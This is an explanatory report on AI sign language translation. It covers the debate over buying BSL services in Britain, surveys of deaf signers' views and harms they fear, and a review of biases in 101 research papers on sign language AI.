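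Hickman and colleagues also fear slower harms. Hearing people may mistake simplified AI signing for real BSL. Deaf children in families that don't sign might learn from an avatar instead of a fluent person and fall behind in language at the age when it matters most. The report describes the harm to children as possible and cites no service that has used AI this way.

### The case for buying

Interpreters are hard to get. Mansell told MPs that she has to wait two weeks for one even when she needs an urgent medical appointment. The shortage in the NHS is bad enough that the Jewish Deaf Association is training its own staff to interpret in hospitals (Cregor, 2026, *Jewish Deaf Association trains BSL workers to interpret at hospital appointments*).

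Much public information also has no BSL version. The 198 items came from the whole of central government, and the government admits that BSL versions of some consultations appear weeks after the English. The Cabinet Office's *British Sign Language 5-year plan* (2026) describes an assessment of BSL software and a workshop with purchasing officials on what is holding back its use on the government's main website. In *AI and British Sign Language* (2025), the deaf charity RNID accepts that AI could in theory translate websites and media. Much like the Surrey review, it distinguishes transport information from, for example, a cancer diagnosis.

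The lack of BSL content is a reason to buy translation software whose output deaf experts can correct before anyone relies on it. The shortage of interpreters would instead justify live AI interpreting, which Hickman and colleagues consider too unreliable at present. A hospital that bought a signing overlay for its website would still need as many interpreters for its appointments.

They also dispute the cause of the shortage. They accept that there are too few interpreters in rural areas and specialist fields, but interpreters elsewhere report being under-employed because of poor booking systems. Public contracts often pay below the market rate, which drives qualified people into other work. If so, better pay and booking might achieve more than software. They fear that AI will reduce demand further, so that more interpreters leave and nobody is available when the software fails. This is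 plausible, but they have no figures showing that AI has displaced interpreters in Britain. Some of this evidence comes from interpreters and their professional bodies, who have an interest in the outcome.

Even for written content, good translation can involve more than translating each sentence accurately. The government hired a deaf-led team with knowledge of health to produce the BSL version of *Locked out*, a report of over 140 pages. The team summarised the report and signed the summary, because a direct translation would have been hard to follow. A buyer who specifies only speed and volume is unlikely to get this kind of translation.

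### Recommendations and the government's response

Hickman and colleagues make eight recommendations. They want purchasing standards specific to BSL that would involve deaf linguists in design, testing and evaluation. Suppliers would have to disclose where their training data came from and how they annotated it. The standards would set separate accuracy thresholds for translation and live interpreting. Before any purchase, deaf experts would help assess whether the service needs AI and could recommend against it.

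Few public bodies could find enough qualified people on their own, so the report proposes a national network of paid deaf experts, with regional branches, to advise on purchases and assess systems. A separate oversight body, with a deaf majority, would investigate complaints and publish its findings. The report's other proposals cover guidance for buyers, measures of social value, permanent advisory groups of deaf people in digital services, and annual public reports.

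Disclosing training data would be a cheap first step. A buyer who learned that a system had trained on glossed television interpreting would know to ask how it handles questions, pointing and the direction of verbs. The network and oversight body would cost far more. Hickman and colleagues conclude that public bodies can carry out the recommendations within existing budgets, but also call for new central funding without estimating the amount. They leave the accuracy thresholds for others to set.

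In November 2026, 14 months after the report came out, disability minister Stephen Timms told Parliament that its recommendations were "under consideration", as recorded in UK Parliament's *Sign Language* (2026). He pointed to a public dialogue on AI and BSL that the government is helping to fund. Seven charities are running it, with RNID coordinating. Participants will hear from specialists before advising the government and industry. The dialogue was still recruiting signers in September, according to RNID's *BSL signers invited to take part in groundbreaking AI project* (2026).

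The BSL Act also requires the government to publish guidance on good practice in communicating with BSL users. In July 2026, four years after the Act became law, the government had yet to publish it. The Rail Delivery Group had planned for its BSL contract to start on 1 October, nearly six weeks before Timms's answer.

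## What deaf signers say about the technology and its harms

Research on what deaf people think of sign language technology has mostly covered Western countries, and often only ASL users. *Nothing about us without us* (Atwell, Bragg and colleagues, 2025) reports an international survey meant to broaden that research. Most of the deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents wanted the technology developed. A third answered neither yes nor no, and some of them would support it only if deaf people were involved throughout.

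### Forty-two answers from five continents

The researchers received 42 responses to their questionnaire between June 2024 and May 2025. They had contacted more than 120 people and organisations in 35 countries, posted in 39 Facebook groups for deaf communities and distributed flyers at a university that specialises in deaf education. They offered the questionnaire in nine written languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, and promised to donate $5 to the World Federation of the Deaf for each of the first 1,000 responses.

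Of these 42 people, 21 were deaf, 12 were hard of hearing and nine were hearing. The 35 countries are where the researchers looked for respondents, not where the respondents lived. When someone had lived on several continents, the researchers divided that person's count among them. By this method, nearly half of the deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents were from North America and none were from South America.

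The survey asked about concerns, benefits and the experiences behind each person's opinion, as well as views of deafness and government policies. It also asked whether sign language technologies should be developed:

| | Deaf | Hard of hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| No | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 7 | 4 | 0 |

A "yes" is hard to interpret because the survey defined the technology broadly, giving dictionaries, translation systems, video editing tools and teaching software as examples. Someone who wants a better dictionary and someone who wants an AI interpreter would both answer "yes".

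The two most common concerns, each chosen by 28 of the 42 respondents, were that hearing people would make money from the technology and that few deaf people were leading or contributing to it. Among the 21 deaf respondents, 17 worried about hearing people profiting and 13 wanted the technology developed, so at least nine held both views. Only 11 of them chose system performance as a concern.

The researchers based their list of concerns on Tran, Ladner and Bragg's *U.S. Deaf Community Perspectives on Automatic Sign Language Translation*. The list didn't include harm to signed languages themselves, so respondents could raise that fear only in a box for other answers. The survey therefore can't show how many people think AI will impoverish their signing.

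More than 80% of the deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents hoped services would become more available, for example in more places or at the last minute. A similar share wanted more technology that works with signing. Fewer chose translation (57% of deaf and 50% of hard-of-hearing respondents), even though much research concentrates on it.

In the written answers, doubts about accuracy came up 12 times, as did the technology's potential benefits. Some of the doubts were about other technology. Several people complained about human interpreters on poor video connections, and one person with no experience of sign language technology distrusted it because automatic captions are so inaccurate. That person's caution was sensible, but it didn't come from using sign language AI, which few people could have tried at the time. Google released SL2T more than a year after the survey closed.

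Atwell and colleagues also suggest that people who see deafness as a cultural identity are more sceptical than those who see it as a disability. The evidence is weak. Only two people chose disability alone. Of the 13 who chose cultural identity alone, ten wanted the technology developed, a larger share than among the 26 who chose both.

The survey was available only in writing, so it probably missed many people who find reading difficult. They might gain the most from a system that translates text into signing. The respondents were aged 26 to 65, so the youngest adults are missing too. Recruiting online and through organisations favoured people with internet access and connections to deaf groups. All four researchers are hearing, and they acknowledge that this shaped their interpretation. With so few respondents, the percentages are weak evidence of deaf opinion worldwide, and the reasons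 people gave are more informative.

### What ASL users learned from video interpreting

Earlier American evidence comes from *Deaf-Safe AI* (2024), by the Advisory Group on AI and Sign Language Interpreting, better known as #DeafSafeAI. The group analysed the discussions in three webinars held in late 2023, though it calls this a survey of people who use ASL interpreters in its press release, *Sign Language Interpreting Leaders Chart a Path for Ethical AI*. Members explain in 3Play Media's *Advocating for #DeafSafeAI Regulations* (2024) that they had no time for a survey in ASL, and that the results don't represent the whole signing community. Two organisations for interpreters and their teachers also led the group, and AI could reduce demand for their members' work.

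Participants wanted every deaf person to be able to refuse an AI interpreter, and they wanted deaf organisations to influence whether services adopt one. They asked whose signing the systems had been trained on, whether those signers had consented and who would be responsible for mistakes.

Much of their caution comes from video remote interpreting, in which a human interpreter appears on a screen. Star Grieser, chief executive of the Registry of Interpreters for the Deaf, told the 3Play Media audience that American hospitals had adopted it without input from deaf people and that it had done great harm. A respondent to the international survey described a friend with cancer who was supposed to watch the screen while in extreme pain. Another respondent liked the service because waiting for an in-person interpreter can delay an appointment.

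The interpreter was human in both cases, so more accurate translation would not have helped the friend with cancer. A hospital could make the same mistake with a perfect AI interpreter if it gave patients no alternative to a screen.

### How deaf translators adapt to their viewers

Tang and Piper (2026), in *Reimagining Sign Language Technologies*, interviewed 13 deaf people in China who make signed videos on subjects such as news, mathematics and mental health. Both researchers are hearing, and they conducted nine of the interviews by text chat and only two in signed languages, through interpreters. The interviews are still useful because the creators explain decisions that a finished translation doesn't show.

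One creator, who makes mental health videos, signs as plainly as she can but writes more advanced captions. Her mother, who finds the captions too difficult, can follow the signing alone, while viewers who read well can use the captions. Software trained on these videos would treat the signing and captions as equivalent, although she made them different on purpose.

In another video, a signer explains "turning point", a phrase common in pandemic news. The signer first makes separate signs for "turning" and "point", so viewers can connect the idea with the Chinese term. One hand then traces a curve while the other points to its lowest part and signs "change". A system that produced one signed sentence for each written sentence would normally give only one of these versions. Signers also choose how to sign brand names. They can fingerspell "Starbucks" for people who know English, or sign "curly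 hair" for people who know the logo.

The creators also disagree about what counts as a good translation. To explain depression, the mental health creator acts out someone who seems fine during the day and cries at night. When Tang and Piper showed different translations of "depression" to another creator, a professional interpreter, she rejected "finding it hard to fall asleep" because that describes insomnia. A third creator explains China's Civil Code through stories about deaf people's experiences. He knows this is informal, and thinks a translator or teacher might have to stay closer to the standard wording.

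A creator who translates song lyrics reads the whole song and divides it into sections before working on single sentences. Most current systems process each sentence without the rest of the text.

These are skilled people preparing videos for an audience, so their methods are too high a standard for a casual text message. A language model could in principle read a whole document or take instructions about its audience. But the Civil Code stories would score lower on metrics like BLEU because of the changes that make them easier to follow.

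### Being misunderstood or given the wrong words

When software speaks for a signer, the listener is likely to take its mistakes for the signer's own. Shaul (2024), in *Presentation to the Language Access Advisory Board*, asks what would happen if an automated interpreter left out his peanut allergy when he ordered lunch, a task that seems low-risk. The waiter would hear an order that sounded fluent and complete, and a deaf customer who couldn't hear the synthetic voice would have no chance to correct it.

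Researchers have documented such translation errors many times, including SL2T's missing claws and another ASL model's translation of yes/no questions as statements. Neither Shaul nor the survey describes a case in which sign language AI misrepresented someone, so the harm to a person is still a prediction.

The nearest evidence comes from human interpreting. *Deaf in AI* (De Meulder, 2025) cites research in which an interpreter's performance lowered people's opinion of the deaf person's abilities. A clumsy machine translation could plausibly have the same effect, especially on a hearing person who has never met the signer.

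### Signing for the machine

If software understands only some kinds of signing, people may change how they sign to suit it. Someone whose phone often fails to recognize depicting signs might describe a car crash with dictionary signs instead, or spell out words in English order. De Meulder, a deaf researcher in the Netherlands, calls this "linguistic subordination" to technology.

Deaf people often adjust their signing so that human interpreters can follow. Tang and Piper cite research in which Chinese creators simplified their signing under pressure from hearing audiences. De Meulder presents similar adjustments for AI as a risk but reports no observations of them.

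Adapting isn't always harmful. The Chinese creators constantly adjust to their viewers, and a person who signs plainly to a phone may still sign normally with friends. The technology would be a greater problem for people who can't adapt easily, perhaps because of another disability or because they grew up with few other signers. De Meulder expects that people who already manage well with interpreters will adjust best to AI.

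Researchers could look for this effect directly by asking deaf people to tell the same story to a phone and to a deaf friend, then comparing the number of depicting signs and the amount of enactment.

### Fewer regional and minority signs

Shaul says signers in Maine use a sign for the city of Portland that people elsewhere understand as "purple". A model trained mostly on signers from other states would probably translate it as "purple". If this kept happening, people in Maine might start fingerspelling the name instead. The local sign would then appear in fewer new videos, and the next model would be even less likely to learn it. Avatars could also discourage local signs by showing everyone the same version.

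Participants in the #DeafSafeAI webinars worried about this, but it is also only a prediction. The gap in the data is better established. De Meulder describes Black ASL, a variety used by Black signers in the United States, as significantly underrepresented in datasets. In some dialects, puffing out the cheeks changes the sign for "lawyer" to "crazy", according to a researcher quoted in Northeastern University's *Survey finds skepticism of sign language tech among Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing community*. A model trained on few signers of these dialects could easily output the wrong word.

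AI's share of any decline would be hard to measure. Human translators also favour widely understood signs when they address a national audience, as some of the Chinese creators do. Deaf schools can develop their own signs, so closing one may remove a place where children learn them. But an AI system trained on many varieties could also make it easier for local people to keep using the Portland sign, by explaining it to visitors.

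### Learners copying faulty signing

Gallaudet University's *ASL and AI tools*, a 2025 statement written by linguists, says that much of the ASL online comes from interpreters or from students who uploaded their homework. It warns that developers collect such videos without considering their purpose. An avatar trained on them could repeat students' mistakes to new students, who might then upload homework containing the same mistakes.

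De Meulder also worries that if colleges under financial pressure replaced some teaching by deaf people with AI trained on interpreters, future interpreters would learn from a copy of interpreted signing. Hickman and colleagues fear a similar effect on deaf children in families that don't sign.

Only part of this process is documented. Developers do train systems on interpreted video, such as the German weather forecasts and the BBC broadcasts, and the interpreting can be poor. Tang and Piper cite a survey of more than 10,000 deaf and hard-of-hearing signers in China, over 90% of whom found television interpreting confusing because it relied heavily on Signed Chinese. Signed Chinese puts signs in Mandarin word order. To ask whether someone knows a long-haired woman, a signer of Chinese Sign Language might sign WOMAN HAIR LONG, point, and sign KNOW with a puzzled expression. The Signed Chinese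 version starts with YOU KNOW and ends with a sign for the question mark.

Learners can also depend on imperfect examples of signing. De Meulder notes that interpreters often become the main signers from whom deaf pupils in mainstream schools learn. But neither De Meulder nor Gallaudet's linguists describe anyone who has learned a mistake from AI. A fair test would be to have an avatar teach one group of students and a deaf signer teach a similar group, then ask deaf judges to rate the students' signing without knowing who had taught them.

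### Interpreters, imperfect tools and who decides

The European Union of the Deaf (EUD), which represents national deaf associations, sets out 11 principles in its 2025 book, *Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*. EUD says AI should complement human interpreters, and institutions should never impose it on deaf people as a substitute, particularly in education, justice and health. It also wants deaf professionals to lead development and users to be able to complain in their own signed language. The BSL technology company Signly supported the book with a fellowship, though the opinions are those of EUD and the author.

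One principle would ban training on footage of interpreters. Developers would have to record native deaf signers instead, which could reduce the influence of spoken languages on the output. The ban would also rule out BOBSL, the BBC collection, and, taken literally, even carefully prepared translations by deaf interpreters. Gallaudet University's linguists make the narrower recommendation to avoid training on new signers and hearing interpreters. To find out how much the source matters, researchers could train one model on interpreted video and another on the same amount of deaf people's own signing, then have deaf viewers compare the results.

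De Meulder shares EUD's concern about imposed technology but is more critical of interpreting itself. Deaf people have to book interpreters, brief them and let them into private conversations, and may still get someone who doesn't know the subject. After one of De Meulder's talks, a deaf person with good access to interpreters admitted to being fed up and said that AI "might finally free us from this system". They expected a backlash if they said so publicly.

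Their reluctance is understandable, because a government could use such a remark to justify cutting interpreting for everyone. De Meulder describes access rights as a slippery slope, where deaf people first reject an inferior service and later find that institutions treat it as normal. De Meulder's main example is video interpreting in hospitals. Anecdotal evidence from some European countries also suggests that services direct young deaf adults to speech-to-text apps when their interpreting hours run out. People who read well might cope with this, but others would lose much more.

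Some deaf people want these tools now, even if they are imperfect. One survey respondent said that automatic captions had changed their life by providing access everywhere, though flawed, and expected machine signing to do the same. Another had faced high interpreting fees and had sometimes gone without an interpreter when their hearing children were young. Without AI, they may realistically have no translation at all. Deaf people also help build these systems, and one of them, a Google employee, conceived SL2T.

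Shaul, a deaf developer whose company collects signing data for AI, recommends using AI to support human work instead of automating it. Rachel Berman-Kobylarz, a deaf lecturer at Northeastern University, uses automatic captions in everyday conversation and is "cautiously optimistic" about sign language technology. She would support only deaf-led companies and wants human interpreters for medical and legal matters.

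Deaf users in European interviews that De Meulder cites consider AI more suitable for short, spontaneous, low-stakes exchanges and for one-way information. They prefer interpreters for long conversations, planned meetings and anything with serious consequences. These guidelines are useful, but Shaul's lunch order would meet nearly all the conditions for using AI until the allergy raised the stakes. A tool for such tasks would need to show the user its translation before sending it, in a form the user could understand.

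De Meulder also imagines a day in the life of a well-educated deaf person. At the doctor's, this person chooses a speech-to-text app over an interpreter because it feels more private, even though the app makes mistakes. Later they ask for a qualified interpreter for a court hearing about discrimination at work, but the court provides AI translation to save money. Both settings are usually listed as high-stakes, but only the court overrules the person's choice.

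## Who sets the research agenda: a review of 101 papers

Sensor gloves, which Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues trace back to around 1990, were among the first tools for recognising signs. The gloves measured hand movements precisely but were awkward to wear. Researchers gradually replaced them with cameras, but inventors kept returning to the idea. In 2016 two undergraduates at the University of Washington won a $10,000 Lemelson-MIT Student Prize for SignAloud, a pair of gloves that sent the wearer's hand positions and movements to a computer. If the computer found a matching ASL sign, it spoke the English word. TechRadar's *These gloves literally turn sign language into speech* suggested that the communication barrier "might soon be a thing of the past".

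A deaf writer in The Daily Dot replied that such devices usually cause deaf people great inconvenience and almost never work well. Bragg, Caselli and colleagues (2021) explain in *The FATE Landscape of Sign Language AI Datasets* that gloves get in the way of signing, miss the face, arms and body, and translate in only one direction. Linguists at the students' university also objected, mainly to how the university had publicised the invention. Joseph Hill was still raising the issue in 2020, in an article titled "Do deaf communities actually want sign language gloves?", which RIT announced in *Hill publishes article in ‘Nature’* (2020).

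The gloves make sense only if ASL is a set of hand gestures that stand for English words. They also make communication the deaf person's problem, since the deaf person wears the equipment while the hearing person listens and has no way to answer in ASL. Few researchers still use gloves, but *Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research* (Desai, De Meulder and colleagues, 2024) found similar assumptions in much newer work.

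### How the review worked

All five reviewers are deaf or hard of hearing. They chose to work without hearing colleagues so that they could discuss bias without worrying about how those colleagues would react.

The review began with 222 papers from January 2021 to November 2023, found by searching an online archive of computer science papers for "sign language". It included only papers on systems that take signing as input, so research on avatars is missing. It also excluded reviews, theses, papers in languages other than English and papers that only studied users. Two reviewers checked each abstract and a third settled disagreements, which left 137 papers.

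They then dropped 26 papers from 2021 and 2022 that had not been peer reviewed. They didn't apply this rule to 2023 papers, because many might still have been under review. They also dropped ten more that turned out not to fit, leaving 101, about half of them from 2023.

Two people coded each paper for four things: how its abstract and introduction justify the work, which datasets it uses, what kind of labels the system learns from, and which existing models it builds on. The counts are fairly objective, but the choice of what to code is less so, because it came from the team's discussion of a few papers its members had picked as typical or likely to provoke debate.

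### What the papers had in common

Sixty-four of the papers present their work mainly as a way to overcome communication barriers between deaf and hearing people. Desai and colleagues accept that these barriers are real but object to how papers describe them. Many imply that all deaf people sign, or that deaf and hearing people have no language in common. Deaf people often read and write the language of the country they live in, but lack access to its sound. Some papers also portray deaf people as lonely or isolated, which makes the technology seem more important and ignores the ways deaf people already manage. The reviewers consider the descriptions in most of the 64 papers oversimplified or inaccurate, but don't give an exact count.

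This focus steers research towards translation into spoken languages. Only a few papers studied a signed language for its own sake, for example by labelling the handshape and movement of each sign or predicting how closely a sign resembles its meaning.

Deaf people might not set very different priorities. In the survey by Atwell and colleagues, respondents recognised that the technology could support access and independence, although many worried about inaccurate translation. The 64 papers may address a real demand, even if they describe it badly.

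The papers used 43 public datasets. Of these, 16 contain only deaf or hard-of-hearing signers, 11 contain a mixture and three contain only interpreters. Another 12 don't specify who the signers were. (These figures add up to 42, not 43.) The three interpreter-only datasets are widely used, appearing in 41 of the 60 papers on continuous signing. All three, including BOBSL and the German weather recordings, come from television. The BOBSL paper discusses at length how translating from English may have affected the signing, but most papers that use these datasets don't discuss such limits.

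Datasets that record deaf people instead of interpreters can still leave out some of the ways deaf people sign. ASL Citizen, a dataset of single signs, asked contributors to copy a model signer instead of showing their own sign for each word. Sem-Lex, a similar dataset, has racially diverse signers but discarded any sign that wasn't on a predefined list, so it could include Black signers without including signs particular to Black ASL. Sem-Lex also counted people as fluent only if they had learned to sign in childhood. About 95% of deaf children have hearing parents, and many of these children learn to sign later or not at all.

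Bragg and colleagues explain that the best mix of signers depends on the product. An avatar has to produce fluent signing, so it may need to learn from fluent signers. A recognition system also needs examples of the variation and mistakes of everyone who might use it. By this reasoning, Gallaudet University's advice not to train AI on new signers suits an avatar better than a phone keyboard.

Of the 101 papers, 51 used glosses. Thirty used glosses alone, 17 combined them with translations, and four combined them with other annotations, such as the features that make up each sign. Glosses leave out information, and Desai and colleagues also point out that there is no single gloss system and that almost no paper explains the one it uses.

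One example is WLASL, the ASL collection behind the single-sign test of GPT-5 and Gemini. Its creators merged labels from several websites, so the label PRESENT covers two different signs, one for a gift and one for the current time, while DORM and DORMITORY are separate labels for the same sign. A model that answers DORMITORY when the label is DORM gets no credit for a correct answer. Improvements on such a dataset can also be misleading. One team used similarities between English labels to improve recognition, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether the method had learned something about ASL or was only compensating for duplicate labels.

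Using glosses doesn't make a paper badly designed, since the model trained with them in *Beyond BLEU* preserved more content than the gloss-free ones.

The last findings concern the models that researchers build on. Fifty-nine papers used video or images as input, and 42 of these started from a model already trained on other material. In 24 cases that material contained no signing, and was typically ordinary photographs or clips of human actions. Thirty-four papers used as input a skeleton from a tracker developed for actions and gestures, which involve much less precise handshapes than signing. Some researchers then remove more information. Selvaraj and colleagues, for instance, recommended a reduced skeleton with no facial points, although the tracker can supply them. None of the papers measured whether pretraining had improved recognition of some signs at the expense of others.

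Google's SL2T scored far higher than earlier models even though it relies on the kind of tracker criticised in the review, perhaps because its much larger training set helped compensate for the tracker's errors.

### The argument from research culture

Desai and colleagues explain these patterns by who does the research. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Most sign language AI researchers are hearing and don't sign.
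2. They therefore see signing mainly in terms of a barrier between deaf and hearing people, and concentrate on translation.
3. Without enough guidance from people who know the language and the community, they choose data, labels and models that are easy to obtain.
4. Later researchers copy these choices, which become standards.

If this is right, the field as a whole could neglect deaf people's interests even if every individual paper followed good practice.

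The review doesn't test the first step, because the team didn't record whether the papers' authors were deaf or could sign. *Co-creation for Sign Language Processing and Machine Translation* (Lepp, Shterionov and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. Lepp and colleagues rated how far 111 articles on sign language translation involved signers, on a scale from −1 (researchers decide without signers and sometimes against their interests) to 4 (a full partnership). Some projects tried to work with signers or include them in the research, but overall the team found that signers didn't have the role in decisions that co-creation requires. They also concluded from the articles that most of the researchers were hearing.

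The review suggests that signers seldom control the research, although papers may not mention all of the signers' involvement. It also doesn't distinguish hearing researchers who sign from those who don't. A hearing linguist who signs would know that a pose skeleton must include the eyebrows, but might still misjudge which products deaf people want.

The second step is weaker because Desai and colleagues don't compare deaf-led papers with hearing-led ones, so they can't show that deaf researchers would have chosen different problems. A paper's stated motivation also may not be why the team chose the project. Authors have to justify their work to funders and reviewers, and overcoming a communication barrier is an easy benefit to explain.

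The evidence for copying is much better, because researchers give it as a reason. *Advancing Text-to-GLOSS Neural Translation Using a Novel Hyper-parameter Optimization Technique* (2023) says it uses PHOENIX-2014T partly because the dataset is widely used, which makes comparison possible. *LLMs are Good Sign Language Translators* (2024) follows "previous works" in choosing its datasets and metrics. In 2026, Ni and colleagues still compared translation systems on PHOENIX-2014T, CSL-Daily and How2Sign.

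But copying a benchmark is often reasonable, because a new method is hard to judge if no other method has been tested on the same data. Deaf researchers would face the same pressure. The fourth step can therefore explain why a poor choice persists, but not who made it.

### Could scarce data explain the same choices?

Bragg and colleagues, a team of four deaf and five hearing researchers, attribute sign language AI's slow progress mainly to a lack of data. In 2021 a typical dataset for sign recognition had at most 100,000 signs, while one for speech could have 5 million words. With so few examples, researchers of any background would be tempted to use subtitled television and models trained on other material. *Sign Language Transformers* (2020) describes PHOENIX-2014T as the only dataset then available for training recognition and translation together.

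The figures that Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues give for several collections make it possible to check how far this explanation goes:

| Collection | Signed language | Source | Signers | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHOENIX-2014T | German | Television weather | 9 | 11 |
| DGS Corpus | German | Conversation | 330 | 50 |
| BSL Corpus | British | Conversation | 249 | 125 |
| BOBSL | British | Television | 39 | 1,467 |

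Data scarcity is a good explanation for the use of BOBSL, which has more than ten times as much video as the BSL Corpus, but not for the continued dominance of PHOENIX-2014T. By 2020, the public part of the DGS Corpus had more than four times as much German Sign Language, from far more people and on many more subjects.

PHOENIX-2014T was more convenient, though. Müller and colleagues note that other free datasets had no agreed division into training and test videos. Scores would probably also have been much lower on open conversation than on weather forecasts, which would have made new methods harder to publish.

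Scarce data also doesn't explain failures that teams could easily have avoided. A team with ten hours of video can still report who the signers were, describe its gloss system, mention the limits of interpreted signing and keep the facial points that its tracker provides. These omissions suggest that many teams knew too little about signed languages or didn't consider these details important. That supports part of the reviewers' explanation, but hearing researchers could correct all four omissions with help from a linguist.

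ASL Citizen shows both influences. Two of the five reviewers helped create it, and the team recruited deaf and hard-of-hearing signers instead of relying on interpreters, as the argument from research culture would predict. But even with deaf researchers, the team faced technical pressure to reduce variation. It asked contributors to copy a model signer because machine learning works better with consistent examples.

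The review establishes the patterns much better than their cause. Desai and colleagues present their explanation as a position, and say only that the authors' backgrounds are a likely cause. A direct test would identify who led each of the 101 papers, then compare deaf-led and hearing-led teams with similar tasks and budgets, though there may be too few deaf-led papers to compare. Another option is to study which decisions deaf people were able to change in projects that gave them a role.

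### What co-creation meant in two European projects

Co-creation means developing a product together with its users, from the first ideas to the finished version. *Lessons in co-creation* (De Meulder, Van Landuyt and Omardeen, 2024) describes how this worked for the European Union of the Deaf (EUD) in two EU-funded projects, EASIER and SignON. Both ran from 2021 to 2023 and aimed to build mobile apps that translate between several signed and spoken languages. EASIER had 14 partner organisations and a grant of €4 million, and SignON had 17 partners and €5.6 million.

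The EU made the most important decision before either project existed, when its call for proposals asked for mobile translation apps and required the developers to work with users. EUD took part because it expected the projects to go ahead with or without it. It joined 13 applications, of which two succeeded, and declined others that seemed tokenistic or proposed uses that deaf organisations had already rejected, such as broadcasting. At the time it had only one employee available for project work, and it had to pay for interpreters at the planning meetings itself.

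EUD led the work on user involvement in both SignON and EASIER and contributed to many other areas. But hearing academics led both projects, and neither had a deaf academic as a principal investigator. Four of the six members of SignON's scientific advisory board were deaf experts, as were two of the four on EASIER's. The board positions were unpaid.

EASIER showed its prototypes to signers in two rounds of evaluation, and their comments helped improve the avatar's mouthing and the app's design. SignON held many community events, but its plan did not schedule any demonstrations of the technology during development, so it got little or no feedback from deaf users on the work in progress. Some developers in the two projects were also reluctant to show unfinished work because deaf audiences had reacted badly to moving stick figures in an earlier project.

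Deaf people changed what SignON was for. The original plans included workplace conversations and, under strict conditions, urgent news broadcasts. After users rejected some of these ideas, the project limited itself to low-risk situations and chose the hospitality industry for its main demonstration.

This influence took a lot of unbudgeted work. Deaf staff arranged interpreters for meetings, taught hearing colleagues how to reach deaf audiences and often had to adjust their own signing so that the interpreters could follow. Some hearing colleagues also pressed them to contribute data. When SignON's Spanish partners had no contacts in the signing community, Van Landuyt, a deaf EUD employee living in Spain, used his own contacts to help organise an event in Madrid. This left less time for the work EUD was paid to do.

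The account relies on informal observations by EUD staff, who hadn't planned to study the projects, and hearing partners might remember things differently. De Meulder also co-wrote the review of 101 papers, so the two sources aren't independent. Even so, the projects provide more direct evidence about influence than the review's counts do. Deaf partners could improve a prototype or rule out a use, but the funder had decided to pay for translation apps before they joined. The argument from research culture therefore needs to include funders as well as researchers.

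Funding also affects how much data researchers have. De Meulder and colleagues argue that projects should ask deaf people to rate even poor systems, because low ratings could persuade funders that complete translation apps are premature. Funders could then pay for collecting more signing and improving separate parts of the technology. If they had done this earlier, researchers might have had more data to use besides weather forecasts.

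Both papers want deaf researchers to lead, with hearing colleagues in support. They reject simply adding a deaf person to every project, because there are too few deaf researchers and many are invited only after others have settled the main idea. *Lessons in co-creation* also calls for more AI training for deaf people. Desai and colleagues caution that even under their own proposal, if the same few well-educated deaf people always lead, the field could continue to neglect everyone else.

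### What has changed since the review

Datasets have grown and now cover more languages. CSL-News, published in 2025, has 1,985 hours of Chinese news broadcasts. YouTube-SL-25 includes about 3,000 signers, and AfriSign has 60 hours of African signed languages. But according to Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues, most large-scale data still come from interpreted broadcasts.

Disclosure about training data hasn't clearly improved. Google has said little about where SL2T's training videos came from, so the review's criticism about unidentified signers applies to the most capable system as well as to small academic datasets.

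Some newer tests address parts of the criticism. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Cripping AI* to using hearing interpreters as the standard for sign language AI, and want developers to start from deaf people's own signing practices. The title comes from crip theory, a branch of disability studies that reclaims a slur and treats disabled people as experts on their own lives. FLEURS-ASL, the test on which SL2T scored 70, avoids the first problem because its interpreters are deaf. But they were translating sentences from English Wikipedia, so the test doesn't fully start from deaf people's own signing practices.

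Changes in authorship are harder to judge because there are too few examples to establish a trend. The Surrey team that wrote the latest major review includes deaf and hearing researchers, and Google now has an advisory committee of deaf organisations. But four hearing researchers wrote the 2025 international survey, even though many of its respondents wanted deaf people to lead.

Desai and colleagues also recommend that researchers describe their backgrounds and relationship to deaf communities in each paper. Both the survey and the Surrey review do this. As of December 2026, no major journal or conference is known to require authors to do this or to report who signed in their training videos. Reviewers could ask who the signers were without waiting for new data or a better model.
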